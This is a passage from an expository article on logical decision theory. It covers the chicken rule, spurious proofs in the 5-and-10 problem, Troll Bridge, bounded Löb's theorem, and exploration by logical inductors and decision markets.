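2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves the action would give.
3. Take the action with the highest of these payoffs.

The halting oracle in the title is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of some sentence, and stops when it finds one, will stop only if a proof exists. The agent can therefore use the oracle to check at once whether PA proves the sentence, without the arbitrary length limit. No real computer could contain such a device, but Slepnev used it to define what a good choice is before anyone tried to build an agent that makes one.

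An agent that follows the rule in the 5-and-10 problem and checks the $10 first illustrates how the rule blocks the spurious proof.

1. Suppose PA proves S, which includes "if A = 10, then U = 0". PA also proves "if A = 10, then U = 10", from the world program.
2. Taking the $10 would then give two different payoffs, which is impossible, so PA proves that A is not 10.
3. The chicken rule therefore makes the agent take the $10.
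4. PA can verify that the proof in step 2 exists and can read the rule in the agent's code. So it also proves that A = 10, and it contradicts itself.

If PA is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove S. Löb's theorem no longer helps, because a proof of S would now make S false.

Consistency is enough only for the action that the agent checks first. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $5, the agent would take the $5 unless PA also proved that it won't take the $10. But PA can't prove that it has no such proof about the $10, since it can't prove any sentence unprovable. PA would then have a false theorem without a contradiction. Excluding this case requires the stronger assumption that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Slepnev's post originally claimed that a violation would make the theory inconsistent, and he changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Another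 reader showed that with two actions it is enough to assume that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

Once PA can't rule out any action, it proves at most one payoff for each, because proving two different payoffs would rule the action out. The agent compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10. A stronger theory, such as standard set theory, can prove that it does so, but PA can't, since a proof that A = 10 would also prove that A is not 5. The agent can compare its options sensibly because PA can't prove which one it will take.

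Like forced exploration, the chicken rule overrides the agent's estimates. But Robbins's experimenter tosses the worse coin on the scheduled rounds, while a sound agent never carries out the chicken rule, which works only as a threat. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version for agents that reason with probabilities, in which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. They present it as a good way to implement ε-exploration.

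### Playing chicken without a rule

Slepnev's 2010 agent has no chicken rule but has some of the same protection. It takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action has a payoff of a million, or any other amount, because a false premise implies everything. The agent would then favor the action it had proved it wouldn't take.

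Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that uses an oracle instead of the length limit. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks each action in turn to see whether PA proves that the action gives that payoff, and it takes the first action for which there is a proof. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it finds no proof that either action gives 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating gives 2, so it cooperates.

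Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. Then PA also proves, vacuously, that taking a gives the best payoff on the list, so the agent's search stops at that payoff. The agent can't take a, because PA is sound. It therefore takes another action that PA proves gives the best payoff, and by soundness it gets that payoff. So a spurious proof can exist only when the agent gets the best payoff on the list.

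This can happen in the 5-and-10 problem. If the agent searches for proofs about the $10 first, it immediately finds a proof that taking the $10 gives $10, and takes it. PA can then prove that the agent won't take the $5, so it also proves, spuriously but harmlessly, that taking the $5 would give $10. An agent with the explicit rule can't prove this much about its own choice.

The protection covers only the agent's own decisions. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would give 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Med", so it also proves that "Med" would give 3. If the search checks "Med" before "High", it wrongly identifies "Med" as the program's best action. The program doesn't act on the result, so its output can't contradict the proof.

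### When chicken is the only safe search

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examined which ways of searching for proofs are safe. His agent has a halting oracle, a finite number of actions and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs in an order it knows. It goes down each list and records the first payoff that PA proves the action gives. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

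He assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and not on how the agent chose it, that PA can prove the true payoff of each action, and that PA is sound. Under these assumptions, the agent records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA proved a false payoff as well as the true one, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action. It would then prove every payoff for the action, so the agent would record the first one on its list.

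Suppose in the 5-and-10 problem the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, and it would take the $5. The statement that the agent won't take the $10 would therefore be true if PA proved it, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove it, and the agent takes the $5. If the list for the $10 started with 7, the argument would fail, because an agent with a proof that it won't take the $10 would record 7 for the $10 and take it.

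This works only if PA can prove what the search order is, because otherwise it couldn't prove which payoff the agent would record. Benson-Tilsen notes that the derivation can't work for every search order, since the same steps with the two actions swapped would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

In general, a worse action displaces a better one if the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff on its list are both higher than the first payoff on the better action's list. Benson-Tilsen proved that, however many actions there are, exactly one displaces every better action and isn't displaced by any worse one. The agent always takes that action.

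A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs in advance can still make the agent safe by starting every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any payoff. If PA ruled out an action, the agent would record ∞ for it and then take some action marked ∞, so PA would have proved the false statement that this action pays ∞. Since PA is sound, it never rules out an action. This search order is another form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that it is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available payoff.

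His proof considers the action whose list starts lowest, say with 7, and supposes that another action yields 8. The agent then chooses the action that yields 8, even if the first would yield 1,000. The argument works whenever payoffs have no upper limit. With a finite set of payoffs, a few other orders are also safe. For example, if there are two actions and the only possible payoffs are 5 and 10, starting the first action's list with 10 and the second's with 5 always leads to the better action.

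Benson-Tilsen claims only "some small evidence" that agents with unlimited access to proofs may have to limit their self-knowledge. His theorem covers agents that record one payoff per action in a known order, so it leaves out many other ways of choosing.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, but his theorem suggests that avoiding spurious proofs may require this. He also asks whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the rule. Such an agent might consider the rule useless because it never takes effect, but the rule has to stay in the code to prevent spurious proofs.

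Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed alternatives, such as rejecting a conditional as silly if its shortest proof works by showing that its first part is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Another suggestion was to give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. cousin_it objects that if both runs of the agent's code in Newcomb's Problem use the same random draw, whoever set up the problem has already told the agent where its copies are. If the draws are independent, a random choice to take one box gives no information about what the predictor did, and the agent ends up with something like causal decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty alone often fails too, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the 5-and-10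 problem can repeat the same spurious reasoning within that 95 percent.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule applies to the wrong proofs. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose. Someone might use a brain scan to prove that the agent will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. Choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, so assuming that the agent chooses 10 leads to a contradiction, from which any claim about the payoff follows. A reliable prediction of the agent's choice could have the same effect.

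This objection doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 requires picturing 10, then it also proves that the agent won't choose 10. The agent would learn of that proof in its first step and choose 10. The objection is more serious for an agent that can check only some proofs, because it might prove both premises without combining them.

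The post also calls the rule a hack, because it removes one kind of contradiction without explaining what "if the agent took the $10" should mean. The same criticism applies to the oracle agent. Under the rule, the agent can use only the conditionals PA can prove, and sometimes PA can't prove enough of them. Slepnev's agent has no answer when PA proves no payoff for some action, and he wrote that he had no good solution for a Prisoner's Dilemma between different programs.

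For agents that use probabilities, the natural counterpart of the rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. But Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. None of these objections involves a case where the rule itself makes an agent reject a good action, as it does in Troll Bridge.

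## Troll Bridge in pure logic (2015)

The chicken rule keeps PA from ruling out any of the agent's actions, so the agent can compare them all before it takes one. Benja Fallenstein noticed that this comparison looks odd when one asks in which mathematical worlds the agent takes an action it actually rejects.

A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The natural numbers are one model. Others, called nonstandard models, also contain extra numbers larger than every natural number. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. In some nonstandard models, an extra number fits the arithmetical definition of a proof of S, so □S is true there even though PA doesn't prove S.

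In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent with the chicken rule takes the $10, so it takes the $5 only in some nonstandard models. The real proofs of what the two bills pay exist in those models too, so the agent would still take the $10 there if it got as far as comparing payoffs. It takes the $5 only where the chicken rule applies first, because in that model PA proves that the agent won't take the $5. So when the agent considers an action it will reject, the only models that count are ones in which PA "proves" that it won't take that action.

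This does no harm when the payoff depends only on the action, but Fallenstein described a problem in which it does. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it pays 0. Since PA is sound, anyone who takes action 1 gets 10, including a program that takes it without any reasoning. But an agent that searches for proofs, from the best payoff to the worst, takes action 2. In every model where it takes action 1, PA proves that it won't, so PA proves that action 1 would pay 0.

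Fallenstein already knew of problems that defeat such agents. If action 1 is the right choice when PA is consistent and action 2 is the right choice when it isn't, the agent can't prove either action's payoff and falls back on its default. The missing proof is at least a sign that the agent lacks information. In Fallenstein's problem, PA proves a definite payoff for each action, and the agent has no sign that one of these payoffs is wrong.

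### The proof-length conjecture

In May 2015, at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant proposed a way to recognize genuine counterfactuals. Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is a genuine consequence of supposing φ when "if φ, then ψ" has a short proof and every proof of "if φ, then not ψ" is much longer. The simplest 5-and-10 problem fits this idea, because the ordinary proof about the $10 is much shorter than the spurious one. Garrabrant deliberately left "genuine", "much shorter" and the proof system undefined. At first, nobody at the workshop could find a good counterexample.

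Sam Eisenstat then found a counterexample, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version. Action 1 gives a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Any other action gives 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", and action 2 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, we would expect action 1 to give 10, but PA proves that it would give 0. To show this, Eisenstat extends PA with the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and gets a utility other than 0. The argument within this extended theory goes as follows.

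1. The payoff isn't 0, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and can read the agent's code. So it also proves that A = 1, and therefore that U = 10.
4. PA therefore proves the added assumption by itself. Adding a sentence that a consistent theory already proves can't make the theory inconsistent, so the enlarged theory is consistent.
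5. The enlarged theory has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent.

PA therefore refutes the added assumption, so it proves "if A = 1, then U = 0". It can't prove the opposite, because in some models of PA, PA is inconsistent. In those models the agent's search succeeds trivially, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. In reality the search fails, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have gotten 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Fallenstein pointed out that the earlier problem is also a counterexample.

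To address the objection that this compares a short proof with no proof at all, Eisenstat also considers an agent that checks only proofs up to some length n. Its search always ends, so PA can prove, by tracing the program's steps, that the agent takes action 2, and "if A = 1, then U = 10" follows because A = 1 is false. That proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 gives U = 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n it is far shorter than the other proof.

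Eisenstat locates the mistake in step 2, an inference from the action back to the proof search that caused it. The step is logically valid, but someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 doesn't usually mean to change what led up to the action. Eisenstat notes that CDT avoids this in a causal graph by cutting the arrows into the action, but logic still has no good equivalent.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by starting the proofs instead from the axioms that PA is consistent and that A = 1. In Eisenstat's example these axioms contradict each other, so they prove everything, but some proofs are shorter than others. U = 10 follows almost immediately from the world program, whereas the proof that U isn't 10 seems to need Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so proof length now favors the right payoff. But an update to the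 post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a variant of logical induction, which required a more general notion of probability.

### The proof that the bridge would explode

Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's example as a story because the abstract version was hard to understand. An agent that crosses the bridge gets +10 if PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent that takes the stream instead gets 0.

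Let C be "the agent crosses" and ¬C be "the agent doesn't cross". The agent has a halting oracle. Benson-Tilsen showed that the order in which such an agent searches can determine what it does, so the order has to be fixed. This agent searches from the best payoff down and checks crossing first.

- Line 1: if PA proves C → U = +10, cross.
- Line 2: otherwise, if PA proves ¬C → U = +10, take the stream.
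- Line 3: otherwise, if PA proves C → U = 0, cross.
- Line 4: otherwise, if PA proves ¬C → U = 0, take the stream.

The search never gets past line 4, because the payoff of the stream follows directly from the world program.

Applying Löb's theorem to the sentence C → U = −10 requires showing in PA that if the sentence is provable, then it is true. The argument therefore assumes that PA proves the sentence and that the agent crosses.

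1. The agent crosses only at line 1 or line 3, so PA also proves either C → U = +10 or C → U = 0.
2. Crossing can't have two different payoffs, so PA proves ¬C. This refutes only C. It doesn't yet make PA inconsistent.
3. Since PA proves ¬C, it also proves C → U = +10, vacuously.
4. PA can verify that the proof in step 3 exists, and it can read line 1 of the agent's code. So PA proves C.
5. PA proves both C and ¬C, so it is inconsistent.
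6. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.

All of this reasoning can take place inside PA. Dropping first the assumption that the agent crosses, and then the assumption about the proof, leaves

□(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves C → U = −10.

The agent therefore takes the stream. If it stopped at line 1 or line 3, it would cross, but PA would have proved two payoffs for crossing and hence that the agent doesn't cross. If it stopped at line 2, it would take the stream, but PA would have proved two payoffs for the stream and hence that the agent crosses. Neither can happen because PA is sound, so the search reaches line 4. The agent gets 0 even though PA is consistent and the bridge is safe.

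The proof in *Troll Bridge* is shorter because it goes straight from the two payoffs in step 1 to the inconsistency in step 5. Readers worked out the missing steps in the comments. Stuart Armstrong noticed another gap. Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. If PA proves A → (□B → B), it doesn't follow that PA proves A → B. For example, let A be □B → B. The first formula is then trivially true for every B, but the second becomes (□B → B) → B, which PA can't prove in general. Dropping the assumption C and applying the theorem to the whole conditional C → U = −10 avoids the problem.

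### Staying put and being certain

The agent's decision to take the stream is easy to defend, because the agent acts only on payoffs it can prove. It can't prove that crossing is safe, since PA can't prove its own consistency. An agent that used PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" could prove that crossing yields +10, and it would cross. But if the troll checked this stronger theory for contradictions, the same argument would apply and that agent wouldn't cross.

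Demski objects instead to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. An agent with no proof either way about crossing would also take the stream, and its reasoning wouldn't look strange, but this agent has a proof that crossing would be a disaster. It also reasons as if crossing would make PA inconsistent, though crossing a bridge can't affect whether PA is consistent.

Some readers thought the reasoning was sound. One argued, roughly, that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Another replied that this is the right inference for an onlooker. PA proves that this agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, so an onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the agent is still deciding, and should consider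 only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed that this was the problem.

The agent treats its own action as an observation, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. Demski compares Troll Bridge with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT is usually thought to recommend against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would cause both the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge.

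Demski also finds the reasoning circular, and uses chess to explain why. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she rejects the move. A reader pointed out that this can be sensible, because someone whose skill varies from day to day should treat a foolish-looking move as a sign of a bad day and expect more mistakes. Demski accepted this for a player who has a separate reason to think the move foolish. But he maintained that the reasoning makes no sense if she thinks the move foolish only because she would play badly afterwards, and expects to play badly only because the move is foolish.

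Demski admitted that the agent in the logical version may be more like the sensible player. It can't know that crossing is safe, so it would cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong. He considers the later version, in which the agent can weigh risks, a much clearer case of bad reasoning.

### Changing the default action

Armstrong also objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when its search finds nothing. This is true of Eisenstat's simplified agent, which looks for only one proof and takes action 2 if the search fails. If it defaulted to action 1 instead, it would take action 1 whatever the search found, and get 10.

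The default makes no difference to the four-line agent, because line 4 always succeeds. Armstrong suggested a more general agent that also searches from the highest payoff down, and claimed that the proof would fail for it. After Demski worked through the case, Armstrong agreed that the proof still works.

For agents whose default does matter, *Troll Bridge* offers two replies. First, if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, its designer needs a way to choose that default in advance, and Demski doubts there is one. Second, the troll can adapt by blowing up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. Demski hadn't checked this version in detail, but the proof still works. The bridge explodes if the agent crosses by default. It also explodes if the agent crosses because it found a proof about crossing, since the earlier steps then show that PA is inconsistent.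 The agent no longer reasons as if it controlled PA's consistency, but its proof that crossing is bad still uses Löb's theorem, so it depends on what would follow if such a proof existed.

### Searches with a length limit

Real programs can check only a limited number of proofs. A reader of *Troll Bridge* argued that this might let the agent cross. If □ means "provable in PA", the agent might not find the proof against crossing. If □ means "provable within the agent's limit", only finitely many sentences are provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply. Demski replied that a version of the theorem exists for limited searches.

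Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as a claim about an agent that checks all proofs of up to k characters, and let f(k) be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then PA also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

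The proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a statement B(k) that is equivalent to "if B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f.

1. Suppose B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. As in Löb's argument, PA can turn this into a proof of p(k). The new proof is longer, but for large k it stays within f(k) characters, so by the assumption about p(k), p(k) is true.
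2. Step 1 establishes exactly what B(k) claims. PA therefore has a single proof that B(k) holds for all large k.
3. To get a proof of B(k) for one particular k, it is enough to add a few lines that name the number. In binary, this takes 20 digits for a million and 30 for a billion, so the extra length grows only with the logarithm of k.
4. For large k, the resulting proof is shorter than g(k) characters. By step 1, p(k) is true.

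The function f must therefore grow faster than the logarithm of k, with some allowance for the length added when PA encodes proofs as numbers. Critch expects this encoding to lengthen proofs by at most a constant factor in a practical system, so f(k) = k is easily fast enough.

Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large enough. This follows from the bounded theorem, because a short enough proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy would make it do so. Each copy's search seems to depend on the other's, so that both would run out and both copies would defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them got it right at first.

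Critch's theorem also applies to Troll Bridge. Suppose the four-line agent searches only proofs of at most k characters, and let p(k) be "if this agent crosses, then U = −10". Suppose also that p(k) has a proof within this limit and that the agent crosses. The agent must then have found a proof that crossing yields +10 or 0. Combining this with the proof of p(k), PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the search is finite, so PA can also prove that the agent crosses, by running the program. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof of p(k) within the limit would thus make p(k) true, so by Critch's theorem, PA proves p(k) for every k above the threshold. The length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of k, as in Eisenstat's example, so for large k it fits within the agent's limit.

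The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold. Demski also warns that a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. An agent that checked only some of the short proofs might never discover that crossing implies an explosion. But unless crossing is its default, it would still take the stream, because it can't find a proof that crossing yields +10.

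## Learning about actions never taken: exploration by logical inductors (2016–2018)

A proof-based agent cannot evaluate an action when PA proves no payoff for it, or when the proof is too long to find. People in that position generalize from experience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave programs a way to do the same with mathematical sentences, including sentences about their own output. But an agent that relies on experience again faces the commuter's problem, because it never experiences the actions it rejects.

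### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means the inductor gives the sentence a probability of 75 percent that day. A slow process also publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

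The traders are programs that read all the prices so far and place orders to buy or sell. A trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to compute its orders for day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. This requirement deals with sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would leave no price at which it makes no trade. If its orders change continuously, there is always a price in between at which it makes no trade, and the inductor can find it.

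Suppose the inductor priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the theorem were published on day 10, the trader would have risked at most $4.50 before then, and its profit would grow by 50 cents a day without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. They value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far, and the trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

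Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can run such a market. Each day, the program combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader wouldn't trade. This lets the inductor predict theorems long before their proofs appear. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, but with a running time that grows rapidly with its input. Each case can be proved in PA by running the program, but the general rule may not be provable there. For large enough n, a logical inductor assigns case n a high probability by day n, however long the calculation takes, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced shares. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and doesn't make decisions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, presents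 it as a partial solution.

### A bet that never pays out

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considered an agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor. The agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day. It takes the $5 if its conditional expectation for the $5 is higher, and the $10 otherwise. We would hope that it learns to take the $10, but Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors it takes the $5 forever.

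His example uses conditional bets, which are void unless some condition holds. Traders can build them from ordinary shares. Let T be "the agent takes the $10 today" and G be "the agent takes the $10 today and receives $10". If q is the probability of G given T, a share of G costs q times as much as a share of T. A trader can therefore bet against the $10 at no net cost by selling one share of G and buying q shares of T. If the agent takes the $10 and receives it, the trader owes $1 and collects q, so it loses 1 − q. If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

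Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day, it bets that the $5 will pay $5 if the agent takes it, and that the $10 will pay nothing if the agent takes it. The other traders are too poor to move these prices much. The agent therefore expects about $5 from one bill and about $0 from the other, and takes the $5. The bet on the $5 is accurate, and the bet on the $10 is void because the agent didn't take it. The rich trader therefore keeps its money and can make the same bets the next day.

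A better-informed trader could take the other side of the bet on the $10 at a very good price, but its bets would be void too. It can't profit from the error, so the market still satisfies the definition of a logical inductor. The definition also doesn't limit how much money each trader starts with. The rich trader is the market's version of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, since the agent could refute the trader's claim only by taking the action that the claim discourages.

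One reader objected that the payoffs in this example are easy to prove, so an inductor would get the problem right if it gave every proved sentence probability 1 and kept its other prices consistent with those sentences. That is true, but the example is meant to stand for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions would yield and has to generalize. Another reader asked whether such a rich trader is a realistic worry. The reply was that logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. The same reader suggested making the market assign every action a probability of at least ε. This wouldn't help, because the rich trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the $10.

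In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposed having each trader make a separate prediction for every possible action. The inductor would then score the trader on its prediction for the action the agent took. He thought this would probably still produce spurious counterfactuals, because a trader could be right about every action the agent takes and wrong about the rest without lowering its score.

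### How much exploration is enough

With ε-exploration, the rich trader loses money because of its error. In Garrabrant's version, the agent immediately takes any action the inductor gives a probability below ε, much like a chicken rule for agents that use probabilities. If the price of T stayed below ε, the agent would take the $10 every day, and a trader could buy a share that pays $1 for less than ε. If the price stayed above ε and the agent never took the $10, a trader could earn at least ε a day by selling T. So while the rich trader makes the $10 look bad, the agent still takes it on about a fraction ε of days, in a pattern that efficient traders can't predict well enough to exploit.

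Suppose the rich trader has $1,000 and loses $10 each time the agent takes the $10. The trader runs out of money after 100 such losses. At an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, those losses take about 10,000 days to accumulate, after which the other traders can correct the price.

As with the slot machines, a constant ε still costs the agent money after it has learned which action is better, here an average of 5 cents a day. Garrabrant also warns that a constant ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions if one of its options is very bad. His more serious objection is that exploring changes how predictable the action is, which matters when the payoff depends on a prediction.

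The remedy in ordinary bandit problems is to explore less often over time, as in Robbins's schedule, but without reducing the rate too quickly. Even a slowly falling rate may not be enough against a rich trader.

If the agent explores with probability 2^−n on round n, the expected total number of exploratory rounds is 1, and the agent has a 29 percent chance of never exploring. A rich trader can easily absorb its losses from so few exploratory rounds, so the agent may take the $5 forever.

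If the agent explores with probability 1/n in round n, the expected number of exploratory rounds grows without bound, but it is only about 7.5 in the first thousand rounds and 14.4 in the first million. A trader that bets against the $10 in every round eventually runs out of money.

However, the rich trader doesn't have to bet in every round. It could bet only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The expected number of exploratory rounds among these is only 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the trader may keep the agent taking the $5 in those rounds forever. Only 20 of the first million rounds are affected, but the stakes could be higher in them. If the bills were worth $5 million and $10 million in those 20 rounds, the error would cost up to $100 million, far more than the agent could gain by choosing correctly in all the others.

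If exploration depends on the inductor's prices, the traders can prevent it entirely. On round 2^k, the agent explores only if the price of T is below 2^−k, so a second trader can buy T to hold its price just above that threshold. Each share it buys is worthless in the end, but buying one on each of these rounds costs only about $2 in total. The same strategy works against any exploration rate that falls to zero and is quick to compute, because the traders can pick rounds far enough apart to keep their total loss finite.

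Garrabrant's solution, published in August 2017, gives every efficiently computable set of rounds its own share of exploration. It uses a probability distribution p that gives some weight to every such set X, for example by distributing the weights over programs that provably run in polynomial time. On the kth round in X, X contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring. The total probability on a round is the sum of the contributions from all the sets that contain that round.

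The contributions of any one set add up to p(X) × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without bound however small p(X) is. A trader who bets against a good action on every round in the set therefore eventually runs out of money. Efficient traders can't pick out any other kind of set, so only these need protection. The total probability still falls to zero, because the weights sum to 1 and each set's contribution shrinks over time.

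For example, if the set of all rounds and the set of powers of two each have weight ½, the probability of exploring on round 1,023 is about 0.05 percent. Round 1,024 is the eleventh power of two, counting 1 as the first, so the probability of exploring then is ½ × 1/1,024 + ½ × 1/11, or about 4.6 percent.

This guarantee can take an extremely long time to have any effect. In the example, the agent is expected to explore at only about 2.8 of the powers of two in the first million rounds. The expected number doesn't reach 10 until the agent has passed some 37 million powers of two, at a round whose number has about 11 million digits. Real weights would have to cover every efficiently computable set, so most sets would get far less than half. The argument also assumes that actions have only short-term effects. The agent should never try an action that would permanently destroy everything of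 value, however rarely it explores.

### Results that arrive late

A March 2018 post pointed out a gap in the obvious proof that this agent explores infinitely often on every such set. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent explores only finitely often on some set. On the kth round in that set, a share in "the agent explores this round" costs about 1/k. A trader that sold one share on each of these rounds would earn 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, and would lose only finitely often. This would exploit the market, which is impossible, so the assumption must be false.

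But the trader may have to wait to find out whether the agent explored. Suppose the result for the kth round comes out only at the 2kth. If the trader sells on every round, its unsettled shares accumulate, and nothing proved so far rules out that it owes $1 on each. Its possible losses then have no limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market. If it waits for each result before selling again, it sells on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th rounds in the set and so on, and earns at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = $2. Most proofs about logical inductors still work with such delays because the trader makes about the same profit each time, but here the profits shrink.

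The post's author still expected the agent to explore infinitely often, and later added a note that the difficulty isn't really an issue. It is enough for the set to contain an efficiently computable sequence of rounds in which each result comes out before the next round in the sequence. That sequence has its own share of exploration, so the trader can sell on those rounds alone, settle each bet in time and still earn an unlimited amount. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often on that sequence, and so on the whole set. The author marked the post as deprecated but maintained that its argument was correct.

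### Markets that advise decisions

Void bets cause the same trouble in markets with human bettors. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, people bet on the result of each option before someone chooses one. Bets on the other options are then void.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever a prediction market gives the higher chance of making a profit. The market currently gives solar 2/3 and wind 2/5. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving its predictions, using a scoring rule under which they normally do best by reporting honestly.

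If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing for correcting the prediction about solar because nobody finds out how solar would have done. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for the correction. Like the rich trader's claim about the $10, the false claim about wind costs nothing, but here the expert also profits from it. The company ends up with the investment the expert considers worse.

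In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, the same group proved that honest prediction is always an expert's single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the company will never choose wind, two experts who disagree only about wind would expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule could make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

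If every option has some chance of being chosen, the market can give honest predictions the best expected score by dividing each score by the probability of the option that was chosen. Suppose the company chooses the option with the better forecast 99 percent of the time and the other 1 percent of the time. When it chooses the unlikely option, the market multiplies the expert's score by 100. The honest correction to solar then has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9, even though the company will probably choose wind. If the expert also lies about wind, that prediction has an expected score of −8/25, which reduces the expert's expected total from about 0.22 to about −0.10.

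The company must sometimes take the worse option, and it must be able to afford the multiplied payments. The most it might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Garrabrant's agent doesn't need multiplied payments because it faces the same kind of decision over and over. It can explore more and more rarely at ordinary stakes because the rich trader's losses still add up.

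Chen and colleagues also found a way to avoid random choices. The company can ask a single expert which option to take and pay the expert according to the result. For many kinds of preference, including wanting the highest expected profit, the expert then does best by recommending the option the company would want. But the company learns only which option the expert recommends.

### The dispute over futarchy

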